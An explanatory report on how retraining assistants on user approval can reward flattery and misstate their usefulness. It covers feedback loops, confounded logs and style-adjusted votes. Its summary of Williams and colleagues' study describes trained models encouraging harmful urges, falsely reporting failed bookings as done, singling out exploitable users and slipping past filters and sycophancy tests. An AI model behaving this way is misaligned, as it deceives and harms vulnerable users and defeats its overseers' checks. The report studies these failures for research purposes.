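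Cursor's tests before each release offer some protection, but a test that compares each version only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. If each version scored 0.1 points lower than the last on a test whose results vary by a point from run to run, the drop would be too small to notice in any single release. After 100 releases, or about three weeks, the score would have fallen by 10 points. A company could catch this by also comparing each version with one from several months earlier.

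### Repeated training with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what an assistant might learn from such a loop when its users give poor feedback. The study simulated all the users, because repeatedly releasing such an assistant to real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

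The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and a second language model, playing the user, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, trained the model on these labels, and repeated the process with the new version until the ratings stopped rising.

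| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful habit or urge | Support for the urge | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Any reply that hid the failure | To claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of it |
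| A user wonders whether to try something risky for the first time | The user's good mood after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly with even the most extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well in almost all cases, though it sometimes gave bad advice about risky actions and already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings and became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit said she was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy. The trained model called the plan clever and told her she was "just borrowing against your future winnings".

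In these first experiments every simulated user was exploitable, meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would object to such a reply, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with groups that mixed exploitable users with others. They also gave the model short notes on each user, like those an assistant with a memory might keep. The notes described exploitable users as gullible or over-reliant on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while behaving properly with everyone else.

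Even if only 2 per cent of users are exploitable, training can teach a model to exploit them once it can tell them apart from the rest. Suppose an encouraging reply scores 5 points more than a responsible one with exploitable users and 5 points less with everyone else. A model that treated everyone alike would lose an average of 4.8 points by being encouraging (0.02 × 5 − 0.98 × 5), so training would discourage such replies. A model that can identify the exploitable users can encourage only them, gaining 5 points from each and losing nothing with the others. The small share of exploitable users may slow learning, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

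The word "gullible" may have made it too easy for the model to tell users apart. The researchers therefore tried a version with equal numbers of both kinds of user, in which the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for the exploitable and blue for the rest. The model learned this pattern faster than it had with the descriptions of character. In another version, both groups began the conversation the same way, and the model could distinguish them only by what they said next. It made more mistakes, behaving harmfully with 75 per cent of exploitable users and 20 per cent of the others.

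### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. The first was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. In the therapy setting this made little difference, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data.

They then had GPT-4o mini screen the conversations so that those it judged harmful would not be used as good examples. They tried several versions of this filter. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned instead to discourage the user from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This was harder for the filter to recognise, and a real user would be less likely to notice it than a missing ticket. In the therapy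 and political settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations from the training data, but the model still became harmful after training on the borderline ones that remained.

Tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the harmful behaviour. Scores barely changed after training in which all users were exploitable, and when 2 per cent were exploitable, they matched the original model's. The test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful replies. Adding safety examples to the training improved the scores but left most of the harm in place, so a company relying on these tests would have wrongly concluded that the safeguard had worked. OpenAI has promised to test for sycophancy before each release, which should help catch an update that flatters everybody, as the GPT-4o update did, but might miss a model that flatters only a few users.

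These experiments show what repeated retraining can do if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do so. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the simulation were unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the risky step usually enjoyed it. They argue that the results matter even if only a small minority of people reward harmful replies. The 2 per cent experiment supports this for therapy, but they didn't run it in the other three settings.

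### Later tests on other models

The same training also made Gemma 2 models harmful, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters (a parameter is one of the model's weights). A later study suggests that the effect depends on both the model and the situation. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters in three of the four settings, leaving out bookings. Half of the simulated users were exploitable. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model behaved with those users than with the rest, and compared this gap with the model's size. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that the gap always grew with size, and −1 that it always shrank:

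| Setting | Rank correlation between model size and the gap |
|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.84 |
| Advice on risky actions | +0.81 |
| Politics | +0.72 |

Larger models therefore exploited users less in the therapy setting but more in the other two. When the researchers told the models in the advice setting to act as therapists, larger models no longer exploited users more than smaller ones did. Larger models seem better both at recognising that a situation calls for caution and at noticing from a user's writing style that the user wants approval.

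In the therapy setting, safety training explained much of the models' resistance to becoming harmful. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful as the smallest models that had it. But a company could not have predicted the outcome by testing models before retraining began. Three versions of the Qwen model all started with no gap, and one ended up worse than much smaller versions.

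The training method may also matter. As Eshuijs and colleagues explain, Williams and colleagues picked the best-rated conversations from a pool of 160, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if it scored well. The newer study compared five replies to the same prompt, which mostly reinforces what a model already tends to write. This difference might explain why larger models resisted in the therapy setting while the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model did not, though the two studies also used different models.

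Eshuijs and colleagues used simulated users and fairly old, small models, and they leave open whether the pattern holds for the most capable ones. Jiang and colleagues provide some evidence about newer models. They told 15 models to steer customers towards an option that the model would not otherwise have recommended. Fourteen did so, and 12 used the customer's distress or lack of money as an argument. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the option in at most 2.1 per cent of its replies. Many recent models can therefore recognise a vulnerable user and exploit the vulnerability when told to, but the study did not test whether training on approval would lead them to do so without being told.

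### Users adapt their requests

The simulated users in these experiments kept the same habits from round to round, but real users learn what an assistant can do. Xiu, Cheng and colleagues studied this at Apple in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023), using logs from 2021 and 2022, when assistants mainly handled short spoken commands such as checking the weather or setting an alarm.

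Each request was scored by how hard its wording was to predict. "What is the weather" scored low, while a question about barometric pressure scored high. In the first month, new users' requests scored 30 per cent higher than those of existing users, but the difference gradually disappeared over six months. Some new users had learned to simplify their requests and others had left. Those who left within a month averaged 10.6, compared with 7.5 for those who stayed.

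Requests with high scores were almost three times as likely to get an unhelpful reply, so an assistant's success rate can rise without the assistant improving if users make fewer of these requests. Suppose 10 per cent of simple requests and 30 per cent of complex ones fail. If users make 600 simple requests and 400 complex ones, 82 per cent succeed. If they later make 900 simple requests and 100 complex ones, 88 per cent succeed, although the assistant is the same and users have given up on 300 complex requests. A company that retrains on the later requests also has fewer examples of the tasks its assistant does badly.

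Current assistants understand much more varied language, so users have less need to simplify their wording. But users may still stop asking for a kind of help that went badly the first few times.

### Dissatisfied users leave

Xiu and colleagues also measured how a bad reply affected return visits. They had people judge whether one reply to each of about 14,000 users was helpful. After adjusting for device, type of request and earlier use, they found that users who got an unhelpful reply were up to 3.2 percentage points less likely to have come back. The gap was largest after about a day and faded within about a week. The researchers didn't assign bad replies at random, so some of the gap could reflect differences between users that they didn't record.

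When dissatisfied users leave, surveys of the remaining users overstate satisfaction. Xiu and colleagues calculate that if 60 per cent of all users are satisfied, and dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to return, a survey of active users would find 68 per cent satisfied. The largest difference they measured was only 3.2 points, for which their formula gives 60.8 per cent. The bias from one bad reply is therefore small, but a user who gets many bad replies may leave for good.

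Suppose 60 users give an assistant an average rating of 0.8 and another 40 give it 0.4. The overall average is 0.64. If 20 of the less satisfied users leave, the average rises to 0.70, although nobody is better off.

Retraining can then make matters worse. A change to the assistant might raise the satisfied group's ratings by 0.02 and lower the dissatisfied group's by 0.04. With all 100 users present, this change would lower the average by 0.004, so training on ratings would reject it. After the 20 departures, it would raise the average by 0.005, so training would adopt it. The 20 dissatisfied users who stayed would then like the assistant even less, and if they left too, the average would rise to 0.82.

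### Tastes move with exposure

Users who stay may also change in what they want. Someone who gets warm, agreeable replies every day may start to find an ordinary reply cold and rate it lower, or they may tire of praise. Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic reply made people more willing to use the same adviser again. But they did not follow participants through repeated use, so their experiments can't show whether people come to prefer agreement over time.

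If tastes do change, each round of training fits the assistant to tastes that the previous round helped to shape. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative prediction, a theory of models that change the data they learn from in this way. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a traffic forecast that sends so many drivers down a recommended route that they block it.

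In a simple linear version, let aₙ be the agreeableness of the assistant after n rounds of retraining. Each round sets it to the level users currently want, and that taste depends on the version they have been using:

taste = 1 + e · aₙ

aₙ₊₁ = 1 + e · aₙ

The 1 is the level users would want if exposure had no effect, and e measures how strongly exposure moves their taste. If e is 0.5 and the first version has a level of 1, later versions have levels of 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. The level stops changing when a = 1 + e · a, which gives

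a = 1 / (1 − e)

The level therefore settles at 2 when e = 0.5 and at 10 when e = 0.9. These values of e are illustrations, not measurements. When e is close to 1, a small change in it has a large effect, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the final level to 20. If e is 1 or more, the level never settles in this model, although in practice there is a limit to how agreeable a reply can be. If users tire of agreement, e is negative, and at −0.5 the level settles at 0.67.

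Suppose the most helpful level of agreeableness is 1, because higher levels bring more false reassurance. With e = 0.9, retraining ends at ten times that level. Users then get exactly what they want, so their ratings give the company no reason to change anything.

### Stable and optimal versions

The theory calls a version that retraining no longer changes a stable point. Let θ stand for a version of the assistant, D(θ) for the data its users produce, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss, or penalty, that version θ incurs on a piece of data z. A stable point θₛ satisfies

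θₛ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₛ)

This means that no other version does better on the data that θₛ produces. But another version would produce different data. An optimal point θₒ takes this into account:

θₒ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) notes that the loss at the optimal point is never higher than at a stable one and can be lower. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) adds that the two points are close when each version changes the data only slightly.

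In the linear example, if the company's loss is just the squared distance between agreeableness and taste, the stable point is also optimal because the distance is zero. The two separate when the company also cares about something other than taste. Suppose it adds a penalty for moving away from the helpful level of 1:

loss = (a − taste)² + 0.5 · (a − 1)²

Each round of retraining takes taste as given and picks the best a. To find the optimal level, the company would instead have to allow for the way a changes taste, by substituting 1 + e · a for taste before minimising. The results are:

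| e | Retraining settles at, without the penalty | Retraining settles at, with the penalty | Optimal level, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.5 | 1.18 |

Repeated retraining brings the assistant close to the level of agreeableness that is best by the company's own loss when exposure to the assistant has little influence on users' taste, but to more than twice that level when exposure has a lot of influence. Each round fits the assistant to users' current taste, without accounting for how a less agreeable assistant would leave them wanting less agreement.

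The penalty still lowers the final level from 10 to 2.5 when e = 0.9. Hardt proves that a strong enough penalty of this kind makes retraining settle however strongly the model influences its data. But the penalty has to measure the distance from a fixed level. If the company penalised only the distance from the previous version, the level would rise more slowly but still end up at 10. Similarly, the KL penalty used in training holds the assistant near its original behaviour only if the company keeps measuring the distance from the original version.

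Hardt draws an optimistic conclusion from this analysis. With a suitable penalty, retraining moves towards the part of people's responses that doesn't depend on the model, which Hardt calls the stable signal. For a video site, that might be the quality of the videos. For an assistant, it would include whatever users liked before the loop began. If they already preferred flattering advice, reaching the stable signal would not guarantee a helpful assistant.

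Hardt also allows the model's influence to vary by type of input. With no penalty, if e were 0.1 for code and 0.9 for companionship, agreeableness would settle at 1.11 for code and 10 for companionship, even if users had initially wanted the same level for both. An average over all conversations would not accurately describe either use.

Tastes probably don't adjust fully within a five-hour cycle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers models in which the data also depend on their own previous state, as slowly changing tastes would. Suppose taste moves 1 per cent of the way towards its new level in each round. With e = 0.9 and no penalty, agreeableness still ends up at 10, but takes about 690 rounds, or 144 days at five hours each, to get halfway there from 1. Consecutive versions differ by less than 0.01, so an A/B test between them would be unlikely to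 detect the difference.

Real retraining may not converge to a stable point as steadily as the linear case does. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies the theory to repeated training on human feedback, with a new reward model in each round. A small change in the reward model can lead to a large change in the policy, which violates one of the conditions that guarantee steady convergence.

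In the linear case, a company could calculate e from the levels of three successive versions. If the levels are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, the second increase is half the first, so e is 0.5. Hardt shows that the same calculation works in the more general model, but not when the data also change over time for other reasons. A company that releases new features and gains new users between versions would have to vary agreeableness on purpose to separate the effect of exposure from everything else.

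## Why data from a trained assistant misstates its usefulness

A company that has trained its assistant on approval (A) may want to know whether one of the assistant's habits, such as reassuring users, makes it more useful. Comparing logged conversations with and without reassurance could give the wrong answer, even if the company had recorded task help (H) for every conversation. This is because the assistant acquired the habit by being trained on approval, which the habit raised, and it mostly reassures users who respond well to reassurance.

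### A causal diagram

Statisticians draw such problems as diagrams in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first affects the second. This diagram has four quantities:

- the user's situation (U), which includes the task, the user's knowledge and their mood;
- the assistant's behaviour (B), such as whether it reassures the user;
- approval (A);
- task help (H).

An arrow runs from U to B because the assistant fits its reply to what the user writes. Arrows also run from U to A and H, since a cheerful user gives a thumbs-up more readily and some tasks are easier to help with. B has arrows to A and H, and the company wants to measure B's effect on H. If users see the result before they rate, another arrow runs from H to A. Training, which is outside these four quantities, uses past approval to set the policy that determines how B depends on U.

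U affects both B and H, so B and H can be correlated even if B has no effect on H. This is called confounding, and it is common in non-randomised data. For example, doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so patients on those drugs may do worse than others even if the drugs work. Training on approval can make confounding worse, because it ties a behaviour more closely to the situations in which users reward it.

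The usual solution is to compare conversations with the same U. A company is well placed to do this because it has a record of all the text the assistant reacts to. But if the assistant reassures every frustrated user and no one else, conversations with the same U also have the same B. Assistants choose their words partly at random, which leaves some variation, but training reduces that too. In the four-reply example, the wrong and blunt reply falls from 30 per cent of replies to 0.1 per cent at k = 10.

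### Fitting the reply to the user

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the programmers who use an assistant bring it routine bugs and the other half bring hard ones. It saves them 30 minutes on a routine bug and 10 minutes on a hard one, whether or not it reassures them. Before training, it reassures half of each group. Programmers with hard bugs are frustrated and like being reassured, so after training it reassures 90 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the others.

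| | Average time saved with reassurance | Average time saved without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 0 |
| After training | 12 minutes | 28 minutes | −16 minutes |

Reassurance now looks harmful, although it still has no effect. If its true effect is τ minutes for everyone, the comparison gives

E[H | B = 1] − E[H | B = 0] = τ + d · (p₁ − p₀)

Here d is the difference in H between hard and routine bugs, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of hard bugs among conversations with and without reassurance. In the example, this is 0 − 20 · (0.9 − 0.1) = −16. A habit that saved 10 minutes would appear to waste 6 minutes. If training had instead led the assistant to reassure people with routine bugs, useless reassurance would appear to save 16 minutes.

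*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) addresses how the choice of model can be confounded in the same way. If users save their hardest tasks for the newest model, its results may look worse than those of the model it replaced.

The user's situation also distorts approval. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of repeatedly improving chatbots in a live product, reports that models trained to predict thumbs-ups relied too heavily on the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest reply. The ratio of positive to negative ratings also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict ratings from the type of request alone.

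A rater's good mood would change which reply training favours if it made one kind of reply more attractive, but not if it raised all scores equally. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) works out the effect for an ideal trained policy. In this report's notation, if a rater's state shifts the difference between two replies' scores by Δ, training multiplies the odds between them by exp(k · Δ). At k = 10, a shift of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7.

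*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a real system in which comparing users gave the opposite answer to comparing options. The system learned which option to choose for each user, using a signal available the same day as its reward. Users who gave that signal were more likely to convert, meaning to do what the company ultimately wanted. But the options that produced more of the signal tended to convert worse, with a correlation of about −0.8. The correlation across users partly reflects who they are, which the system can't change by choosing a different option. The correlation across options became positive when the signal was counted over a longer period. The −0.8 is also less certain than the correlation across users, because it has only one data point per option.

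### Algorithmic confounding in recommender systems

Researchers studying recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products, met this problem before chatbots became common. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) examines what happens when a system learns from choices that its own recommendations have influenced. Its diagram has the same structure as the one above. Users' preferences affect their past choices, which shape what the system recommends, and also affect what they choose next.

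Each simulated community had 100 users, who each chose one new item per round. An item had a fixed value for each user, and users knew roughly 98 per cent of that value before choosing. They also favoured items near the top of the list, multiplying the value they knew by n^−0.8 for an item in nth place. An item in tenth place therefore counted for 16 per cent of what it would have in first.

The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that knew every item's true value. They trained each system either once, after 50 rounds, or in every round after the first ten. To measure how alike users' behaviour became, they paired similar users and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen.

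After a single round of training, users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference soon faded. With repeated training, all four ordinary systems made users' choices more alike than the ideal one did, and users gained no corresponding value. Users who got less value also tended to have choices more like their nearest neighbour's. The extra similarity came from what the systems put at the top of the list. It did not depend on misleading users, who could judge items almost perfectly. These results come entirely from simulation, though, and an assistant usually gives one reply, whereas a recommender offers a list.

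Chaney and colleagues also warn that data from one recommender can bias later tests towards similar recommenders. The same could happen if a company scored a new assistant by how closely its replies resembled the old assistant's logged replies that users had liked. A blunter assistant would score badly because users had seldom seen blunt replies, even if they would have found them useful. *T-RECS* (2021), a tool for simulating recommender systems, includes the same comparison of single and repeated training, so other researchers can vary its assumptions.

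### A correlation that changes sign

Confounding makes it hard to measure a behaviour's effect under the current policy. Even a company that avoids confounding may misjudge the effect under the next policy, because training changes which replies occur. In the four-reply example, the covariance of H and A is +0.086 before training and −0.056 at k = 10.

Suppose the company tests the original assistant carefully. It has it answer the same prompt many times, checks every reply and fits a straight line to the relation between approval and correctness. The slope is the covariance divided by the variance of A, or 0.086 / 0.066 = 1.3. The company then uses this slope to predict how many replies will be correct as approval rises:

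| Training pressure | Average approval | Correct replies, predicted | Correct replies, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 46% | 65% | 65% |
| k = 3 | 62% | 86% | 78% |
| k = 7 | 73% | 101% | 65% |
| k = 10 | 79% | 108% | 48% |

The prediction is too high at k = 3 but has the right direction. By k = 7 it is above 100 per cent, which is impossible for a share and would alert the company that something was wrong. If H were measured in dollars or minutes, there would be no such limit to reveal the error. The original test was correct, but it described a mixture of replies in which unpopular ones were usually wrong, and training removed most of the unpopular ones.

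*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, states that a reward model may predict well on the replies it learned from but badly on the trained policy's replies, which can include ones that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data.

*CharacterFlywheel* reports a similar problem. In a small study, its models for predicting thumbs-ups and whether users would continue the conversation broadly agreed with its main preference model about which versions were better, and scores rose from version 7 to version 12. But the paper concludes that these models were unsuitable as a direct training reward. The thumbs-up models favoured long answers over clarifying questions, because users often skipped rating an early question and rated the final answer instead. They also rewarded the pleasantries people exchange at the end of a conversation, as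 happened with Meta's hearts.

After an experiment with version 12 failed, the team used the signals only as additional scores for ranking several candidate replies. This is probably safer, since other scores also affect the choice. But picking the highest-scoring reply is still a form of optimisation, and in the four-reply example it did more harm than good with 32 candidates.

### The Lucas critique

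A change of policy can also change how people respond to the same reply. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas raised this objection to the large statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. The models assumed that relationships estimated from past data would hold under a new policy. Lucas argued that many of these relationships came from people's decisions, which depended on what people expected the government to do.

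His best-known example is the link between inflation and output. In Lucas's model, a seller sees the price of their own product but not the general price level. When all prices rise unexpectedly, the seller mistakes part of the rise for stronger demand for that product and produces more. In a simplified form,

output = normal output + s · (inflation − expected inflation)

As long as expected inflation stays constant, each extra point of inflation steadily brings s more output in the data. A government might conclude that permanently higher inflation would permanently raise output. But once sellers expect the higher inflation, the term in brackets averages zero and the gain disappears. A more precise estimate of s would not have prevented this mistake.

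An assistant's expressions of confidence could work the same way. Suppose it answers 100 questions. It sounds certain in 60 cases and is right in 57 of them. It says it is unsure in the other 40 and is right in 20 of them. Acting on an answer saves the user 10 minutes if it is right and loses 50 if it is wrong, while ignoring it has no effect. Acting saves time on average only if the answer is right more than five times in six, so users act on the confident answers and ignore the rest.

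In the logs, H averages 7 minutes for confident answers and zero for unsure ones, or 4.2 minutes overall. The company concludes that confidence helps and trains the assistant to sound certain every time, expecting H to average 7 minutes. But its answers are still right only 77 per cent of the time. If users keep acting on every answer, they lose an average of 3.8 minutes per question. Once they notice that confident answers have become less reliable, they stop acting on them, and H averages zero.

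The 3.8-minute loss has the same cause as the error in the reassurance example, since the original assistant was confident mainly when it was right. Lucas's critique explains the next step, in which users change their own rule for acting. Whether they do depends on what they can see. Jones and colleagues' participants became wary of an unreliable model only if they learned the right answers, so users asking about a diet or a career might keep acting on unreliable advice for a long time.

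Lucas thought that a forecaster could predict how people would respond to a new policy if those people understood it, and that unannounced changes would have unpredictable effects while people worked them out. This is a problem for companies that frequently release new versions. Cursor can change its model several times a day, so its users can hardly learn how much to trust one version's confident answers before the next version replaces it.

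Lucas accepted that the economic models predicted the next few quarters well, and denied only that this made them reliable guides to a change of policy. The same caution applies to Meta's accurate predictions of hearts, because they covered only versions that had not learned directly from hearts.

### Adjusting votes for style

A common response to these problems is to adjust approval for features that might win it undeservedly, such as length or bold text. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested such adjustments on Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors enter a prompt, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The researchers analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models, counting only the text that users saw before they voted.

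They extended the Bradley–Terry formula so that a vote depends on both the models and the style of the replies:

P(reply 1 wins) = σ(β₁ − β₂ + Σ γ_f · Δ_f)

β₁ and β₂ are the strengths of the two models. Δ_f is the difference between the replies in feature f, such as the amount of bold text, and γ_f measures how strongly that difference goes with winning. The first version of the analysis included headings, lists, bold text, code blocks and emoji. A fuller version added length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary.

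The table shows how much the odds of winning rose with a typical difference (one standard deviation) in each feature:

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |

The estimates shrink because long replies also tend to have more lists and bold text. Adjusting for lists alone would also remove part of the association with bold text and length. Varied vocabulary had the strongest positive association in the full analysis (+16.8 per cent), and it could reflect good writing, technical terms or a topic that calls for them.

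The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The website's own leaderboard uses a different adjustment. In July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Someone who already thinks GPT-5.3 is the better model may find the new order more believable, but they didn't get that belief from the votes.

Zilinskas and colleagues then looked for evidence of what the adjustment had removed. A model's average use of bold text, lists and headings correlated with its original rating at 0.60 and with its adjusted rating at 0.46. The change in a model's rating correlated with its formatting at −0.98, so the models that used the most formatting fell furthest. This last correlation shows only that the adjustment worked as intended. It would be about as strong whether formatting had misled the voters or helped them understand the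 replies.

A little algebra shows why. Let ΔQ be the difference in quality between two replies and ΔF the difference in formatting. Suppose that votes depend on ΔQ + s · ΔF, where s is the undeserved advantage that formatting brings. Suppose also that better replies tend to have more formatting, so that ΔQ = c · ΔF + e, where e is the part of quality unrelated to formatting. Then

ΔQ + s · ΔF = (s + c) · ΔF + e

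Only the sum s + c can be estimated from the votes. Adjustment subtracts the whole sum and keeps e, so what it removes could be all bias (if c is zero), all quality (if s is zero), or a mix of the two. More votes would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not help divide it into s and c.

Comparison with outside tests did not settle whether adjustment removed some quality. For 38 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability, the correlation was 0.72 with the original ranking, 0.70 after adjustment for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven ability tests the researchers used. It may therefore have removed some quality, but the differences between the original and formatting-adjusted rankings were small enough to be chance. Such tests also measure performance on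 set problems, which may differ from H for the people who voted.

In the full analysis, bold text was linked to a 15.8 per cent increase in the odds of winning when users voted after one exchange, but only a 3.1 per cent increase when they voted after several. Perhaps people rely less on appearance once they know more about each model. But users chose whether to continue, so those who did may have had different tasks or been more careful readers from the start.

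### CARE and hidden confounders

Style adjustment requires someone to name the suspect features first. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to find confounders that nobody has measured. Their method combines scores from several language-model judges. These judges often make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data, and averaging their scores doesn't remove those mistakes.

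CARE assumes that the judges' scores reflect one hidden factor for quality and others for confounders, such as a liking for long replies. It starts with Θ, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the scores, and splits it into two parts:

Θ = S − L

S contains direct links between particular judges, and most of its entries are zero. L contains the links created by hidden factors that affect many judges at once. The simpler form of the method, CARE-SVD, treats the strongest pattern in L as quality and the rest as confounders. A second form, CARE-Tensor, divides the judges into three groups whose scores are independent once the hidden factors are fixed, and uses the relations among all three groups to separate the factors.

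CARE-SVD can recover the factors only if they are independent, differ in strength, and affect the judges in clearly different patterns. Formally, these patterns must be orthogonal, though small departures from orthogonality cause only small errors. Even then, the method needs a basis for identifying one factor as quality. By default, it assumes that quality is the factor the judges share most strongly.

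Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 public datasets with 11 to 20 small judges. On the six datasets with numerical scores, CARE-SVD had the lowest error every time. The largest improvement, 26.8 per cent on UltraFeedback, is relative to taking the judges' most common score. Compared with their average score, the improvement on that dataset was 9 per cent. Results for choices and yes-or-no judgements were more mixed, as these four datasets show:

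| Dataset | Accuracy of simple averaging | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| PKU-BETTER | 72.6% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER | 71.7% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 63.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |

CARE-Tensor beat simple averaging on all six datasets of this kind, while CARE-SVD did worse than averaging on three. CARE-SVD was less sensitive than averaging to some superficial changes in replies. Adding emoji or formatting changed its scores by 0.38 points on average, compared with 0.51 for averaging, and adding a fake citation changed them by 0.23, compared with 0.33.

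These results show that modelling shared errors can improve agreement with a reference score. They are weaker evidence that CARE can recover H, because success on Chatbot Arena means predicting users' votes and success on UltraFeedback means predicting GPT-4's scores, both of which are themselves ratings.

Flattery could also violate CARE's assumptions. Suppose every judge's score equals Q + 2C plus an error of its own, where Q is quality and C is flattery. Quality and flattery then affect every judge in the same proportion, so the correlations among judges depend only on this sum, and no method can separate Q from C using those correlations alone. CARE would treat the sum as quality, although it gives flattery twice the weight of quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the factor chosen as quality against a small set of human-rated replies. That would help if the raters knew how the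 replies had turned out, but raters who liked the flattery would confirm the error.

A company also couldn't apply CARE directly to its thumbs-up logs, because the method compares several judges' scores for the same reply. In an ordinary conversation, only one user sees each reply, and that user usually doesn't rate it.

### When the flattering feature is part of the help

Adjustment works best when a company can observe the feature that wins undeserved approval and knows that it doesn't help the user. Suppose that users give a heart to 2 per cent of replies with an emoji and 1 per cent of those without, however good the reply is. A new version uses emoji in 80 per cent of its replies, up from 20, and the rate of hearts rises from 1.2 to 1.8 per cent. If the company compares the two versions separately on replies with emoji and replies without, it finds no change in either rate, and so correctly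 sees no sign of better replies. Both versions must write some replies of each kind, because if the new version always used emoji, it would have no replies without them to compare.

A company can't adjust in this way for something it hasn't recorded. For example, a count of compliments or exclamation marks could miss flattery that works by leaving out the other person's point of view, as the sycophantic replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments tended to do. The company could have a language model label such omissions, but it would still class any replies the model missed as honest.

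The adjustment can also remove too much. Suppose that a new version saves users 10 minutes more than the old one, 4 because its instructions are more accurate and 6 because it sets them out in numbered steps that people can follow. A company that compared only replies with the same number of lists would credit the new version with only 4 of those minutes. In the causal diagram, the steps are part of the behaviour B, and some of B's effect on H comes through them. Reassurance can also help users, for example if it persuades a nervous student to attempt a problem. The same sentence might merely please another student who was going to attempt it anyway, so a company could not classify all reassurance as flattery or all of it as help.

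For their own arena, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the original and adjusted rankings side by side, and randomly varying the formatting of replies while keeping the content the same. The experiment would show how much formatting changes votes. To find out whether formatting also helps people, the arena would need to record what they managed to do with the replies.

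## Econometric methods for estimating usefulness

To estimate task help (H), a company has to record users' results as well as their approval (A) and determine what made the results differ. Economists and medical researchers have worked on both problems for decades. Some of their methods need few assumptions but take months, while others take days but are reliable only if a strong assumption holds.

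### Random access

The most direct method is to decide by chance who gets the assistant and then compare results. Let Z be 1 for people with access and 0 for everyone else, and let Y be a person's result. The average effect of access is

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in their tasks, knowledge and mood, which removes the confounding described in the previous section. The difference between the groups' average outcomes estimates average H, with H counted as zero for people who have access to the assistant but never use it.

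A company may also want to know what the assistant does for people who use it. It can't compare users with non-users, because they differ in other ways. It can instead treat access as an instrumental variable, which is a source of variation that moves the cause under study and affects the outcome in no other way. If D is 1 for people who use the assistant,

effect of use = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0])

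Suppose a firm gives a free subscription to a random half of its employees, and 60 per cent of them use the assistant for their monthly report. In the other half, 20 per cent pay for the assistant themselves and use it for the report. Employees with the free subscription finish the report 0.8 hours sooner on average than those without it. The free subscription changed whether 40 per cent of them used the assistant, so it must have saved those people an average of 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 hours.

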